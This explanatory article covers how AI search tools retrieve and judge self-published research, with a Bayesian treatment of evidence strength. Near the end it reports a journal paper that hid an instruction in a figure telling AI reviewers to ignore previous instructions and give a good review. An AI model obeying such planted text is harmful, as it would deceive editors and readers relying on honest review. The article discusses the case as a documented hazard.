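# How AI search tools judge the credibility of self-published research

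## How AI search works and what self-published research is

An AI search tool answers a question by retrieving documents, usually web pages, and writing a reply with links to some of them. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode all work this way. The reply comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A model that retrieves documents and uses them to answer with citations is called a search-augmented language model. Some of the pages it retrieves report self-published research, which its authors made public without review by a journal or conference. Such research ranges from excellent to worthless, so a tool that relies on it needs some way to assess its quality.

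Take the question "Does magnesium help people sleep?" and four imaginary documents that disagree about it:

- In a journal article, researchers report a trial with 200 adults and find no effect.
- In a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review or without it, another team reports that 60 adults with insomnia fell asleep 15 minutes sooner on magnesium.
- In a repository deposit, a file uploaded to a site that stores papers and data, an independent researcher re-analyses older trials and finds a benefit only in people whose diets lack magnesium.
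- On a blog, an engineer describes 90 nights of switching between magnesium and identical dummy capsules, and reports sleeping worse on the magnesium.

The journal trial is the largest and the only one that outside experts checked. But the re-analysis might explain why the two trials had different results, and the blogger's dummy capsules are a sensible precaution. Someone with all four pages open could work some of this out, but an AI search tool usually gives its users a few paragraphs and some links.

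### From the question to the answer

AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for a tool that Amazon's cloud-computing business offers to software developers, describes the basic steps of an AI search. The language model sends one or more queries to the search tool. The tool looks them up in a web index, a searchable collection of stored pages, and returns a title, web address and text snippet for each result. The model uses these to write an answer with citations. If the first results don't answer the question, the model can reword the query and try again.

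The model may also answer without searching. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the request concerns established facts or the fundamentals of science. The magnesium question could fit either description. If the model answers from its training alone, the user sees no sources to judge.

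When ChatGPT searches through an outside provider, it typically rewrites the question first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on immune cells. ChatGPT might begin with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results, follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google uses a related technique, which it calls "query fan-out", in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. The model produces several queries at once, so a question about a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The wording of a query affects which sources come back. "Magnesium sleep benefits" and "magnesium insomnia randomised trial" are both fair versions of the original question,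 but the first seems more likely to bring up blogs and shops, and the second the journal article and the preprint.

An AI search tool can only find pages that are in its index, and a page must also rank high enough to reach the model. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index and core ranking systems as ordinary Google Search, and a page must be eligible to appear there with a snippet. For ChatGPT, the site must let OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, visit it. Neither company requires peer review. Google says its ranking focuses on high-quality content, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's ranking weighs several factors meant to find relevant and reliable information. It is unclear from these descriptions how a preprint ranks against a journal article on the same subject.

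Developers who build their own products on these models can restrict the search further. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 web domains that the search may use. Its sample list for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide contains PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), a registry of clinical trials, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. With that list, the magnesium blog and the repository deposit would not reach the model, regardless of their quality.

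### Where information about a source drops out

The model starts with little information about each page. In Anthropic's tool, a search result contains the page's address, title, date of last update and some of its content. It has no field for whether the work was peer-reviewed or later retracted, so the model has to infer both from the text, title or address.

Search results can leave out the label that identifies the imaginary preprint as not peer-reviewed. The EQUATOR Network (2022), which promotes good reporting of health research, noted that medical journal editors advise authors to choose archives that clearly label preprints this way. Suppose this archive does so in a banner above the title. As Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains, Google makes snippets mainly from the text on the page that best fits the search, so the same page can have different snippets for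 different searches, and it shortens them when necessary. A search on magnesium and sleep will probably bring up the sentence about falling asleep 15 minutes sooner, not the banner, which mentions neither topic. The result's title may also lack the word "preprint", because Google generally takes it from the page's own title element, and sometimes from links to the page, and neither has to include the word. Google is describing the results that people see, and other search systems may choose their excerpts differently. But any system that picks text for its relevance to the question could leave out the label, because people rarely ask about review status.

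The web address is often the best remaining clue to what kind of work a document is. A model may recognise the domain of a well-known preprint server. The address of a repository deposit is less useful, since one repository can hold accepted articles, datasets, slides and essays.

The banner may reappear when the tool opens the page. AWS separates "search", which returns titles, addresses and snippets, from "fetch", which retrieves the content of a particular page. OpenAI's tool treats searching the web, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. Only OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can use the tool to open pages and find text within them. Two answers can therefore cite the same preprint after one model received the full text and another only two lines of it.

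Tools that fetch pages can still miss warnings about them. AWS's tool serves stored copies of pages by default, and a copy stored before a retraction would lack the notice. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the search results before they enter its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. This removes a great deal of irrelevant material, but it may also remove a line such as "this article has not been peer reviewed", depending on what the code treats as relevant. Developers using OpenAI's tool can also set how much text from the results reaches the model, with a low setting for questions that need only a few details.

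The model then writes its answer. Even if it had every label, it might write "Research suggests that magnesium helps people fall asleep about 15 minutes faster", with a link. "Research" could mean the journal article or the blogger's 90 nights. The reader can't tell from the sentence that the finding comes from one unreviewed trial with 60 people, or that a larger trial found no effect.

The citation restores only part of this. In AWS's tool, it gives the source's title and address and marks the part of the answer that the source supports. Anthropic's citations also include up to 150 characters of the cited text, which is enough for the main finding but seldom for the number of participants and the review status as well. Citations cover only some of what the model retrieved. OpenAI offers developers a full list of the addresses that the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer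 than the list of citations. The model could therefore have consulted the journal article even if it is missing from the links beside the answer. OpenAI sensibly advises ChatGPT's users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, but this leaves them with some of the work that the tool was supposed to save.

### Self-published and peer-reviewed work

"Self-published" describes how research became public, not who wrote it. Researchers at a leading university may post a preprint, and a journal may publish the same paper a year later, often with changes, while the preprint stays online. An AI search tool can then retrieve either version, or retrieve both and treat them as two studies.

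A repository is a site that stores papers, data and other files. It often gives each item a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent identifier that lets people cite and find the item even if its web address changes. Journal articles and many preprints also have DOIs, which look much the same, so a DOI doesn't show that anyone checked the work. A blog post usually has only a web address. A paper's venue is the journal, conference or preprint server where it appears.

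The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) defines peer review as the critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who are usually not part of a journal's editorial staff. The committee acknowledges that people widely debate the actual value of peer review, but credits it with giving manuscripts a fair hearing, helping editors choose among them and often improving how authors report their work. It also notes that a peer-reviewed journal doesn't have to send every manuscript to reviewers or follow their recommendations, so publication in one does not always mean that reviewers approved the paper.

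| Form | Who decides that it appears | Expert review beforehand | What can happen to it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | An editor | Usual for research papers | The journal can correct or retract it |
| Preprint | The authors, subject to the server's rules | Not required | The authors can post new versions, and a journal may publish one |
| Repository deposit | The person who uploads it, subject to the repository's rules | Not required | The uploader can often add new versions |
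| Blog post | The author | Not required | The author can edit or delete it without notice |

The last column matters because a search tool may retrieve a document long after someone has found a mistake in it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), quoted in *Amending the Scientific Record* by the publisher MDPI, defines a retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers that an article's flaws are too serious for them to rely on its findings. Lesser errors call for a correction. ICMJE also allows a journal to retract an article and republish a changed version if the error was honest, the underlying science appears valid and the new version passes further review.

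Misconduct is another ground for retraction. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's updated guidance covers papers whose authorship nobody can verify, undisclosed use of AI, and fraudulent papers sold by businesses called paper mills.

Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, a retracted article should remain public with a clear label. This is sensible for the historical record, but a search index can keep returning the article, and a snippet can omit the label "retracted" just as it can omit "preprint". Blog posts have no comparable system, so a blogger may add a prominent correction at the top of a post or leave the error there for years.

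### Three distinctions

**The credibility of a source and the truth of a claim.** *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) draws on decades of communication research to separate the credibility of a message from source credibility, meaning people's attitudes towards the entity that the message comes from. It also distinguishes presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source ("journals are reliable"), from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about the source. Both are reasons to expect a claim to be true or false, but neither makes it so. If magnesium does disturb the sleep of some healthy engineers, the blogger who says so is right, even with low standing. A credibility signal is any feature that someone takes as evidence of reliability, such as a DOI, a famous university or a long list of references.

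The word "source" also has more than one meaning. Schuster and colleagues use it for the originator of the message, such as a newspaper or a person, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, use it for a unique web address that an AI search tool cites. For the re-analysis in the repository, the originator is a researcher who may not be well known, while the address belongs to a repository that may be. A tool that extends the repository's good reputation to everything stored in it conflates the two.

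**Source suitability and citation fidelity.** Suitability is whether a type of source is credible enough for the question, and fidelity is whether the cited page supports what the answer attributes to it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a separate scale for each. Their suitability scale runs from 1 to 5 and depends on the subject as well as the type of source. A personal blog may be acceptable on cooking, but it scores 1 on medicine. A discussion forum also scores 1 on medicine but 5 on programming, where developers' forums carry authority. Their fidelity scale runs from claims that the page fully supports, through claims that have lost a critical qualifier, to claims with no basis in the page.

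An answer can pass either test and fail the other. If it accurately repeats the engineer's result as medical evidence, it is faithful to an unsuitable source. An answer that cites the journal article for the claim that magnesium works has a suitable source but misreports it. The preprint doesn't clearly fit any of the six source types that Seo and colleagues use, because their "research" type means peer-reviewed academic publication. An answer that repeats the preprint's finding exactly, without mentioning that nobody has reviewed it, would also get the top score for fidelity, because the scale compares the claim in the answer with the content of the page.

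The search system that selects documents and the model that uses them to write an answer may come from different companies. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may send search queries from business and university accounts to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. If Bing returned only the blog, the model could not have weighed it against the journal article. If Bing returned all four documents and the answer still followed the blog, the fault lies with the model.

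The boundary is blurred because the model writes the queries and may decide which pages to open. It is also hard to see from outside, as both Seo and colleagues and Allaham and Diakopoulos observe. When an answer about magnesium leaves out the journal article, the list of citations doesn't show whether the article was missing from the index, ranked too low, filtered out, or given to the model but not cited.

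## What a DOI, a preprint server and peer review tell a reader

A DOI, a preprint server's name and a journal's name are among the easiest clues to quality for an AI search tool to find. They are also easy to read too much into, because the organizations behind them check different things, and some check very little.

### DOIs

Publishers, preprint servers and repositories get their DOIs from registration agencies, which work under the DOI Foundation. One of these agencies, Crossref, warned in 2016 that people mistake DOI registration for a seal of approval, and described a DOI as "a tool, not a badge of honor". *Scholarly records in Crossref*, a more recent Open Pharma post written in Crossref's voice, takes the same position. Crossref's DOIs account for 94% of global DOI usage and cover 170 million objects, including books, journal articles, preprints and grants.

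Besides the lasting link, registration provides metadata, a structured description of the work that computers can read. Crossref compares identifiers to the barcodes on groceries, because what matters is the thing they are attached to and the information and services around it. Crossref and DataCite, another registration agency, have published a guide to the metadata that can help people judge whether to trust a work. The people who create or look after the work can supply this metadata, so the record may be poor if the depositor is careless. The guide is deposited on Zenodo, a general research repository, and has the same kind of DOI that the imaginary re-analysis of magnesium trials might have.

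The text behind a DOI can change. On medRxiv, a preprint server for health research, authors can post a revised paper under the original DOI, and the older version moves to a history tab. If they withdraw the paper, the same DOI leads to a page with a statement of the reasons. So an AI answer that cited the magnesium preprint last year may now link to a paper with different numbers, or to one its authors have withdrawn.

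Some strings look like DOIs but aren't. Crossref's *DOI-like strings and fake DOIs* discourages its members from using them, and Crossref has also warned about organisations that issue fake DOIs. A model that sees a string in DOI format in a snippet can't tell from the format whether anyone registered it.

A missing DOI is just as weak a signal. If the engineer with the dummy capsules moved the blog post to a repository, the post would get a DOI, but its evidence about magnesium would not change.

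### Screening at preprint servers and repositories

The host's name is more useful than the DOI because most preprint servers have someone look at a paper before posting it, though what that person looks for varies a good deal.

medRxiv has some of the most detailed screening rules. Software first checks the text for plagiarism by comparing it with existing material. According to medRxiv (2022), volunteer clinicians and health professionals then mainly consider whether the manuscript presents health research, with methods and data, and whether posting it could harm the public. Under rules in force in June 2024, medRxiv also checked for ethical oversight, the registration of clinical trials and details that could identify a patient. Screening typically took two to four days and did not assess the study's quality. When the server launched, MDedge's *Preprints come to medicine* reported that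 screeners would not scrutinise a paper's design or the strength of its science.

These rules still exclude some work. The imaginary magnesium preprint would have needed approval from an ethics committee or a similar body, and an ID from a recognised trial registry. The engineer would probably have needed both too, since medRxiv requires registration however few people take part, and ethical oversight even for samples researchers take from themselves. The engineer may therefore have posted the 90-night capsule experiment on a blog for reasons unrelated to how carefully it was run.

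A trial ID shows only that a registry entry exists. Registration is most valuable when researchers commit to a plan before they see the results, because they then can't quietly switch to whichever outcome came out best. But medRxiv asks authors who haven't registered a trial to do so retrospectively, so a reader has to open the entry to see whether it came before the trial.

**bioRxiv**, which covers biology, screened submissions in 24 to 48 hours and turned away only about 5%, according to bioRxiv (2022). Its staff can discuss difficult manuscripts, such as one that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer, with the founders or outside advisers. They may decide that such a paper should wait for peer review, usually because of the effect its findings could have on the public. This policy is reasonable, but it makes screening strictest where a false claim would do the most damage. A false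 claim that magnesium makes people fall asleep 15 minutes sooner would get much less attention. Because so few manuscripts are turned away, passing the screening is weak evidence of a paper's quality, although the rules may also deter some people from submitting at all.

**arXiv**, the largest preprint server, covers physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields. Its volunteer moderators hold the highest degree in their subject and have more discretion than medRxiv's screeners. They can decline a paper because it lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarised or falsified material, or needs a lot of revision. They don't send comments to authors, and arXiv says explicitly that moderation is not peer review.

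Preprints.org, which the publisher MDPI supports, accepts work from every field. According to the March 2025 version of its *Instructions for Authors*, trained editors typically took 24 hours to check that a paper was new, met basic ethical standards, disclosed conflicts of interest and contained no "harmful, provocative, controversial, or pseudoscientific statement". *What is an Advisory Board* (McPhee, 2026) reports that more than 300 academics now help to evaluate and screen submissions. The ban on controversial statements is strange, because plenty of correct findings have been controversial. Preprints.org also accepts case reports and hypotheses, which medRxiv refuses.

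Moderators at SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, look at papers before they appear, usually within three days. The server's *Moderation Policy* requires a paper to be scholarly and at least minimally informative, but the moderators do not evaluate papers thoroughly.

**Zenodo** does the least to vouch for its contents. It "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions", as it explains in *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, and leaves that job to peer reviewers and expert communities. It does prohibit some kinds of content, including:

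- advertising and personal opinion pieces
- entries that consist of an abstract and nothing else
- papers that AI produced without any human research behind them
- material from journals that falsely claim to have had it reviewed

The last item matters for search tools because a document that describes itself as peer-reviewed may not be. Zenodo is more tolerant of disputed ideas than Preprints.org. It treats speculative and possibly mistaken work as part of scientific debate, and may label it with links to reviews instead of removing it.

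Zenodo expects depositors to disclose substantial use of AI, but it won't remove a deposit merely because they didn't (*What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*). Readers therefore can't tell from a missing disclosure whether AI was used.

None of these checks would reliably stop a well-prepared fraud. Someone who invents a trial can also invent its ethics approval, and preprints about bixonimania, a nonexistent disease, did get online.

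A reader can't always tell from the host's name whether a paper has been peer reviewed. medRxiv doesn't accept papers that a journal has already published, and Preprints.org doesn't accept papers that have appeared in any peer-reviewed venue, so their papers normally start out unreviewed. SocArXiv accepts papers at any stage, including after publication. On arXiv, it can depend on the type of article. Since late 2025, arXiv has required proof that a journal or conference accepted a computer science review article or position paper after peer review, The Decoder reported. A computer science review article posted there this year has therefore usually passed peer review, while an experimental paper may not have. A search tool that marks down every arXiv paper by the same amount will misjudge some of them.

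### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

The rule for review articles was one of several that arXiv introduced because of AI-generated submissions. According to Gault (2026), it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author in January 2026. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. Authors also risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples references to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

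On October 1, 2026, arXiv went further and limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had grown from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

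Submissions to arXiv still rose to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is limited evidence, but there are reasons to doubt that the cap will reduce the total by much. It doesn't affect anyone who submits one or two papers a month. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

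Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap on principle. She argues that researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from one question to the next in days, and that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its volunteers' available hours. She has a point that a limit on the number of papers restricts fast, careful researchers as well as spammers. But rejected papers count towards the limit, as Avasthi notes, which gives authors a reason not to submit weak work. Moderators also screen papers less effectively when they have too many to read.

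The arXiv cap limits how many papers one person can submit. It doesn't change the standard each paper has to meet, so it makes very little difference to someone reading a single paper.

### How much peer review adds

Peer review could make journal articles better than preprints in two ways. Editors and reviewers may reject the worse papers (selection) or get authors to correct their mistakes (improvement).

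Suppose a journal has accepted the magnesium preprint, but a reader has found only the preprint. How far to trust it depends on whether peer review mostly selects good papers or mostly improves them. If it mostly selects, the preprint deserves almost as much trust as the journal's version, since it is nearly the same paper and has passed the same test. But if review mostly improves papers, the preprint still contains whatever the reviewers made the authors fix, so the reader should find the journal's version.

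One very large study gives partial evidence on both effects. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for references to papers that don't exist, which language models are prone to invent. The 13 models tested in *GhostCite* (2026) made up between 14% and 95% of their citations. Made-up references are a good test of quality control because a careful author should have almost none, and anyone with a search engine can look for them.

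Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in two large databases of scholarly work and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic references, cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked for in Google Scholar. Some real references still failed to match, for example because of odd formatting. This had happened at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT, so the researchers used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. The method estimates the total number of invented references but can't identify with certainty which ones they are.

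| Collection | What it holds | Papers in the audit | Estimated share of references that were invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 261,928 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles | 374,807 (from a 10% sample) | 0.27% |

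If the trends up to August continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The true number is probably higher, partly because the audit accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented title with enough citations would have passed, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of cited titles there that match no real publication.

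Invented references were slightly more common in the peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central than in the preprints on bioRxiv, although both collections cover the life sciences. The comparison isn't a fair test of peer review, because the collections contain different papers and the researchers extracted their references in different ways. But it does make it hard to argue that a journal's name guarantees a sound reference list. SSRN had a high rate even though all of its papers in the audit had DOIs. That rate may be due more to SSRN's subjects than to its screening, since the social sciences had high rates of invented references and social scientists reportedly use AI heavily for writing.

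The invented references were also spread thinly across papers. Most of the growth came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match. The number of papers where at least half had no match increased much more slowly. If two of a paper's 50 references don't exist, a reader who checks three could easily miss both.

arXiv's moderators provide a fairly clean example of selection, because they accept or reject papers without suggesting changes. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts. Moderators don't systematically check references, so they were presumably reacting to other faults that tend to accompany invented ones. They still let through an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted.

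To see how journals change a paper, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references, which may be invented, with their published versions. They found that 85.3% of these references were still there, so only about one in seven had been removed. Journals might do somewhat better than this suggests, because some of the unmatched references may have been genuine works missing from the databases, which no journal should have removed. The comparison also measures only improvement in papers that were published, so it leaves out preprints that journals rejected, possibly because a reviewer noticed the references.

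Among the journals in PubMed Central, the top tenth by scientific impact had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth had markedly more, with no clear trend in between. For most journals, then, a somewhat higher rank is little reason to expect fewer invented references. The audit can't show why the leading journals did better. They may attract more careful authors, choose papers more carefully or check them more.

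At leading conferences the problem looks smaller, though the figures aren't directly comparable. *GhostCite* extracted 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight top venues in AI and computer security, and flagged 2,530, or about one in 870, as potentially problematic. Those papers date from 2020 to 2025, so many of them came before ChatGPT, and a flag means only that the search found no sufficiently similar title. *GhostCite* also tested whether models could spot invented citations on their own, and they were right 38% of the time on average. That is worse than guessing, so an AI search tool would have to look the references up.

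Peer review can still be useful when it misses invented references. An invented reference is a sign of carelessness, but it may not affect the main result, and reviewers may reasonably spend their time on the methods instead. A sleep researcher who never opens the reference list could still notice that the magnesium trial gave its dose at the wrong time of day, or that its conclusion goes beyond its data. They might also recognise that a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider that error more common than invented references and much harder to detect automatically.

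Researchers have to compare the methods and conclusions of preprints with those of the published versions to find out how often review fixes problems of this kind. Selection is harder to measure, because a preprint can remain unpublished for reasons unrelated to its quality. Its author may have changed jobs or never sent it to a journal. An unpublished preprint from six years ago may have failed review several times, but one from last month has had no chance to pass it, so the date is worth checking before counting the lack of a journal version against a paper.

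Even a thorough peer review does not include replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript, and many findings that passed review have later failed to replicate. Experts have checked the imaginary journal article on magnesium for flaws in its account of the trial, but nobody has yet repeated the trial with another 200 adults.

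### What each signal covers

| Signal | What is checked | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | That someone has registered the identifier, if the link works | Whether the work is correct, or whether anyone has reviewed it |
| arXiv | Scholarly interest, originality, presentation and subject area; new authors also need an endorsement | Methods and results in detail; the reference list, systematically |
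| bioRxiv | Whether the paper is in scope, and whether its conclusions could harm the public | Whether the conclusions are right |
| medRxiv | Plagiarism, risk of public harm, ethical oversight, trial registration and patients' privacy | Study design and strength of evidence; whether registration came before the trial |
| Preprints.org | Earlier publication, basic ethics, conflicts of interest and harmful or pseudoscientific statements | Whether the methods support the conclusions |
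| SocArXiv | Whether the paper is scholarly and minimally informative | Quality, in any depth |
| Zenodo | Whether the content is research and not spam, advertising or unsupported AI output | Scientific correctness and quality |
| Peer-reviewed journal | Usually methods, reasoning and reporting, as experts judge them from the manuscript | Whether the result replicates; often, whether every reference exists |

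## How much weight a self-published paper should get

When an AI search tool repeats a preprint's finding, judging whether it trusted the preprint too much or too little requires a standard for how far a paper should change a reasonable person's mind. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides one, although someone still has to supply the numbers for it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

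The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). A test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people has a ratio of 9, so a positive result multiplies the patient's odds of having the disease by 9.

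A reader can treat a paper in much the same way. Suppose that, based on everything else known, the claim that magnesium helps people with insomnia fall asleep sooner has a 20% probability of being true. Suppose also that a team like the one behind the imaginary preprint would report a benefit 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The preprint then has a ratio of 3, so it raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. If the same finding in a peer-reviewed journal had a ratio of 6, it would raise the probability from 20% to 60%.

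| Evidence for the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 20% | Probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preprint | 3 | 43% | 0.3% |
| One peer-reviewed paper | 6 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Two independent preprints | 3 × 3 = 9 | 69% | 0.9% |
| Ten pages that copy one preprint | 3 | 43% | 0.3% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the real gap between preprints and reviewed papers could be much smaller or larger. But even rough numbers show why a tool shouldn't ignore every self-published paper, which would leave its estimate at 20% and waste real evidence. It also shouldn't report the preprint's finding as fact, since at 43% the claim is still more likely false than true.

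A source can also be so unreliable that its reports carry no information. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, which models partly reliable sources, calls such a source a "randomizer" because it is equally likely to report a claim whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its reports don't change the odds. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) similarly gives testimony from a discredited witness little or no effect on belief. The engineer who slept worse on magnesium may be a poor guide to its effects on other people, which would be a reason to ignore the blog post but not to think that magnesium works.

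Evidence against a claim has a ratio below 1. If the journal trial that found no effect had a ratio of 1/6, it would outweigh the preprint, and the two together would lower the probability to 11%. But the trial tested adults in general, while the preprint tested people with insomnia. If that difference weakened the trial's ratio to 1/2, the probability would be 27%.

A search tool has no access to its users' prior beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different priors can often agree on how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. A sleep doctor and a magnesium enthusiast could both use "one unreviewed trial with 60 people found a benefit" to update their own priors, but neither could learn much about the strength of the evidence from "research suggests".

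### Copies and shared mistakes

Multiplying the ratios of two preprints is valid only if the preprints are independent. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a source is independent if its report isn't affected by what other sources report. Two teams that each ran their own magnesium trial without knowing the other's result would meet this condition.

Ten web pages that copy one preprint add no evidence for its finding. Once the preprint exists, the copies are as likely to appear if the finding is false as if it is true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. A tool that mistook them for ten separate studies would multiply the odds by 3 ten times and end up more than 99.99% sure of the finding, when it should be 43% sure. Experiments in "How models choose between sources that disagree" measure how much repetition affects real models.

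The philosopher Alvin Goldman raises the same problem about experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He argues that even if people's opinions deserve some trust by default, an extra person who agrees doesn't always add weight, so a novice shouldn't always side with the larger group. His first example is a guru whose followers would repeat anything the guru said. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word, however many of them there are.

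An article that repeats a paper's claim can add some evidence if the writer checked the claim first. If a health journalist asks two outside statisticians about a preprint, and would have dropped the story had they objected, the published article should get a likelihood ratio above 1, though probably well below that of a second trial.

With the ratios above, a tool that counted a preprint and its journal version as two studies would reach 82% instead of 60%.

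Papers can also share mistakes without copying each other. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) observes that "independent" can mean more than one thing, and that two reports may vary independently while their reliability is correlated. Suppose both magnesium teams measured sleep with the same brand of wristband, which mistakes lying still for sleeping. Neither team influenced the other, but if one is wrong, the other probably is too. The two preprints together then justify a confidence between 43% and 69%.

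When sources are independent, agreement between them is also evidence that they are reliable. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) works through a case in which witnesses report the colours of balls from a box with unknown contents. After two witnesses report white, each has about a 95% chance of having told the truth. If a third then reports black, that chance falls to 83% for the first two and is only 76% for the third, although all three were equally prone to lie at the outset. By the same reasoning, a preprint that contradicts several independent studies becomes less credible and makes those studies slightly less credible too.

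### Why neither paper settles an extraordinary claim

Suppose the preprint instead reports something much less likely, such as a single dose of magnesium curing insomnia for life, with a prior probability of 0.1%. The preprint would raise that probability to 0.3%, while a peer-reviewed paper would have raised it to 0.6%.

If researchers tested 10,000 claims, of which 10 were true, and reported success for 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, they would publish 6 correct papers and about 2,000 incorrect ones. A paper picked at random from this group would have roughly a 1 in 330 chance of being correct.

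Seven independent preprints, or four independent reviewed papers, would be needed to push the probability above one half. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that no mistake or fraud affects several papers at once. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) simplifies erroneous testimony differently, averaging over error rates of up to 20% instead of assuming that the rate is known. For a very unlikely claim, the probability depends almost entirely on that rate.

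Journal acceptance matters most for claims that were neither very likely nor very unlikely to begin with. An extraordinary claim needs evidence with a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or thousands, which peer review is unlikely to provide.

### What should change the ratio

A ratio of 3 for every preprint would be a crude average. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, outside appraisals of their expertise (such as credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An AI search tool has more information than a novice on most subjects, but it often has to make the same kind of choice, and most of the list also applies to papers.

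Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments, because most of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice may be able to check "exoteric" statements, which lie outside the field. A novice may also notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior expertise. But quick, smooth replies can reflect training in debate. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide when there is a lucrative market for it. Language models have now made polished writing very easy to produce, so a well-written preprint deserves little extra weight for its style.

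Some authors go further and write for AI judges directly. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a paper with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and write a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The trick is not confined to preprints, as this paper was published in a biomechanics journal. The publisher has since retracted it.

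**Shared data and code** make a paper more credible because a false result is easier to expose when anyone can re-run the analysis. Authors who know that their results won't survive this have a reason not to share. Retraction Watch reported that a psychology journal retracted a paper on 1,923 adults who used AI for work tasks after its only author refused to share the data with the editors. One of the first clues was that the bars in a chart didn't match their number labels, which is exoteric evidence in Goldman's sense because a non-expert can check it. Still, a link to a dataset is weak evidence until someone has opened it.

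Conflicts of interest usually make a positive report more likely when the claim is false. Suppose a magnesium seller funds the preprint and would publish a benefit 75% of the time if magnesium worked and 50% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability that magnesium works falls from 43% to 27%. If the seller had instead reported that magnesium was useless, the finding would deserve more weight than usual.

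An author's record can reveal problems that a venue's screening misses. Retraction Watch reports that the preprint server Research Square withdrew three manuscripts because their submitting author was involved in a paper-mill network. Major journals had accepted other papers from the same network. A tool that treats having no record like having a bad one will penalise every newcomer.

An independent replication is best treated as new evidence with its own likelihood ratio. A successful second trial raises the probability that the magnesium claim is true from 43% to 69%, while a failed one of equal strength lowers it from 43% back to 20%.

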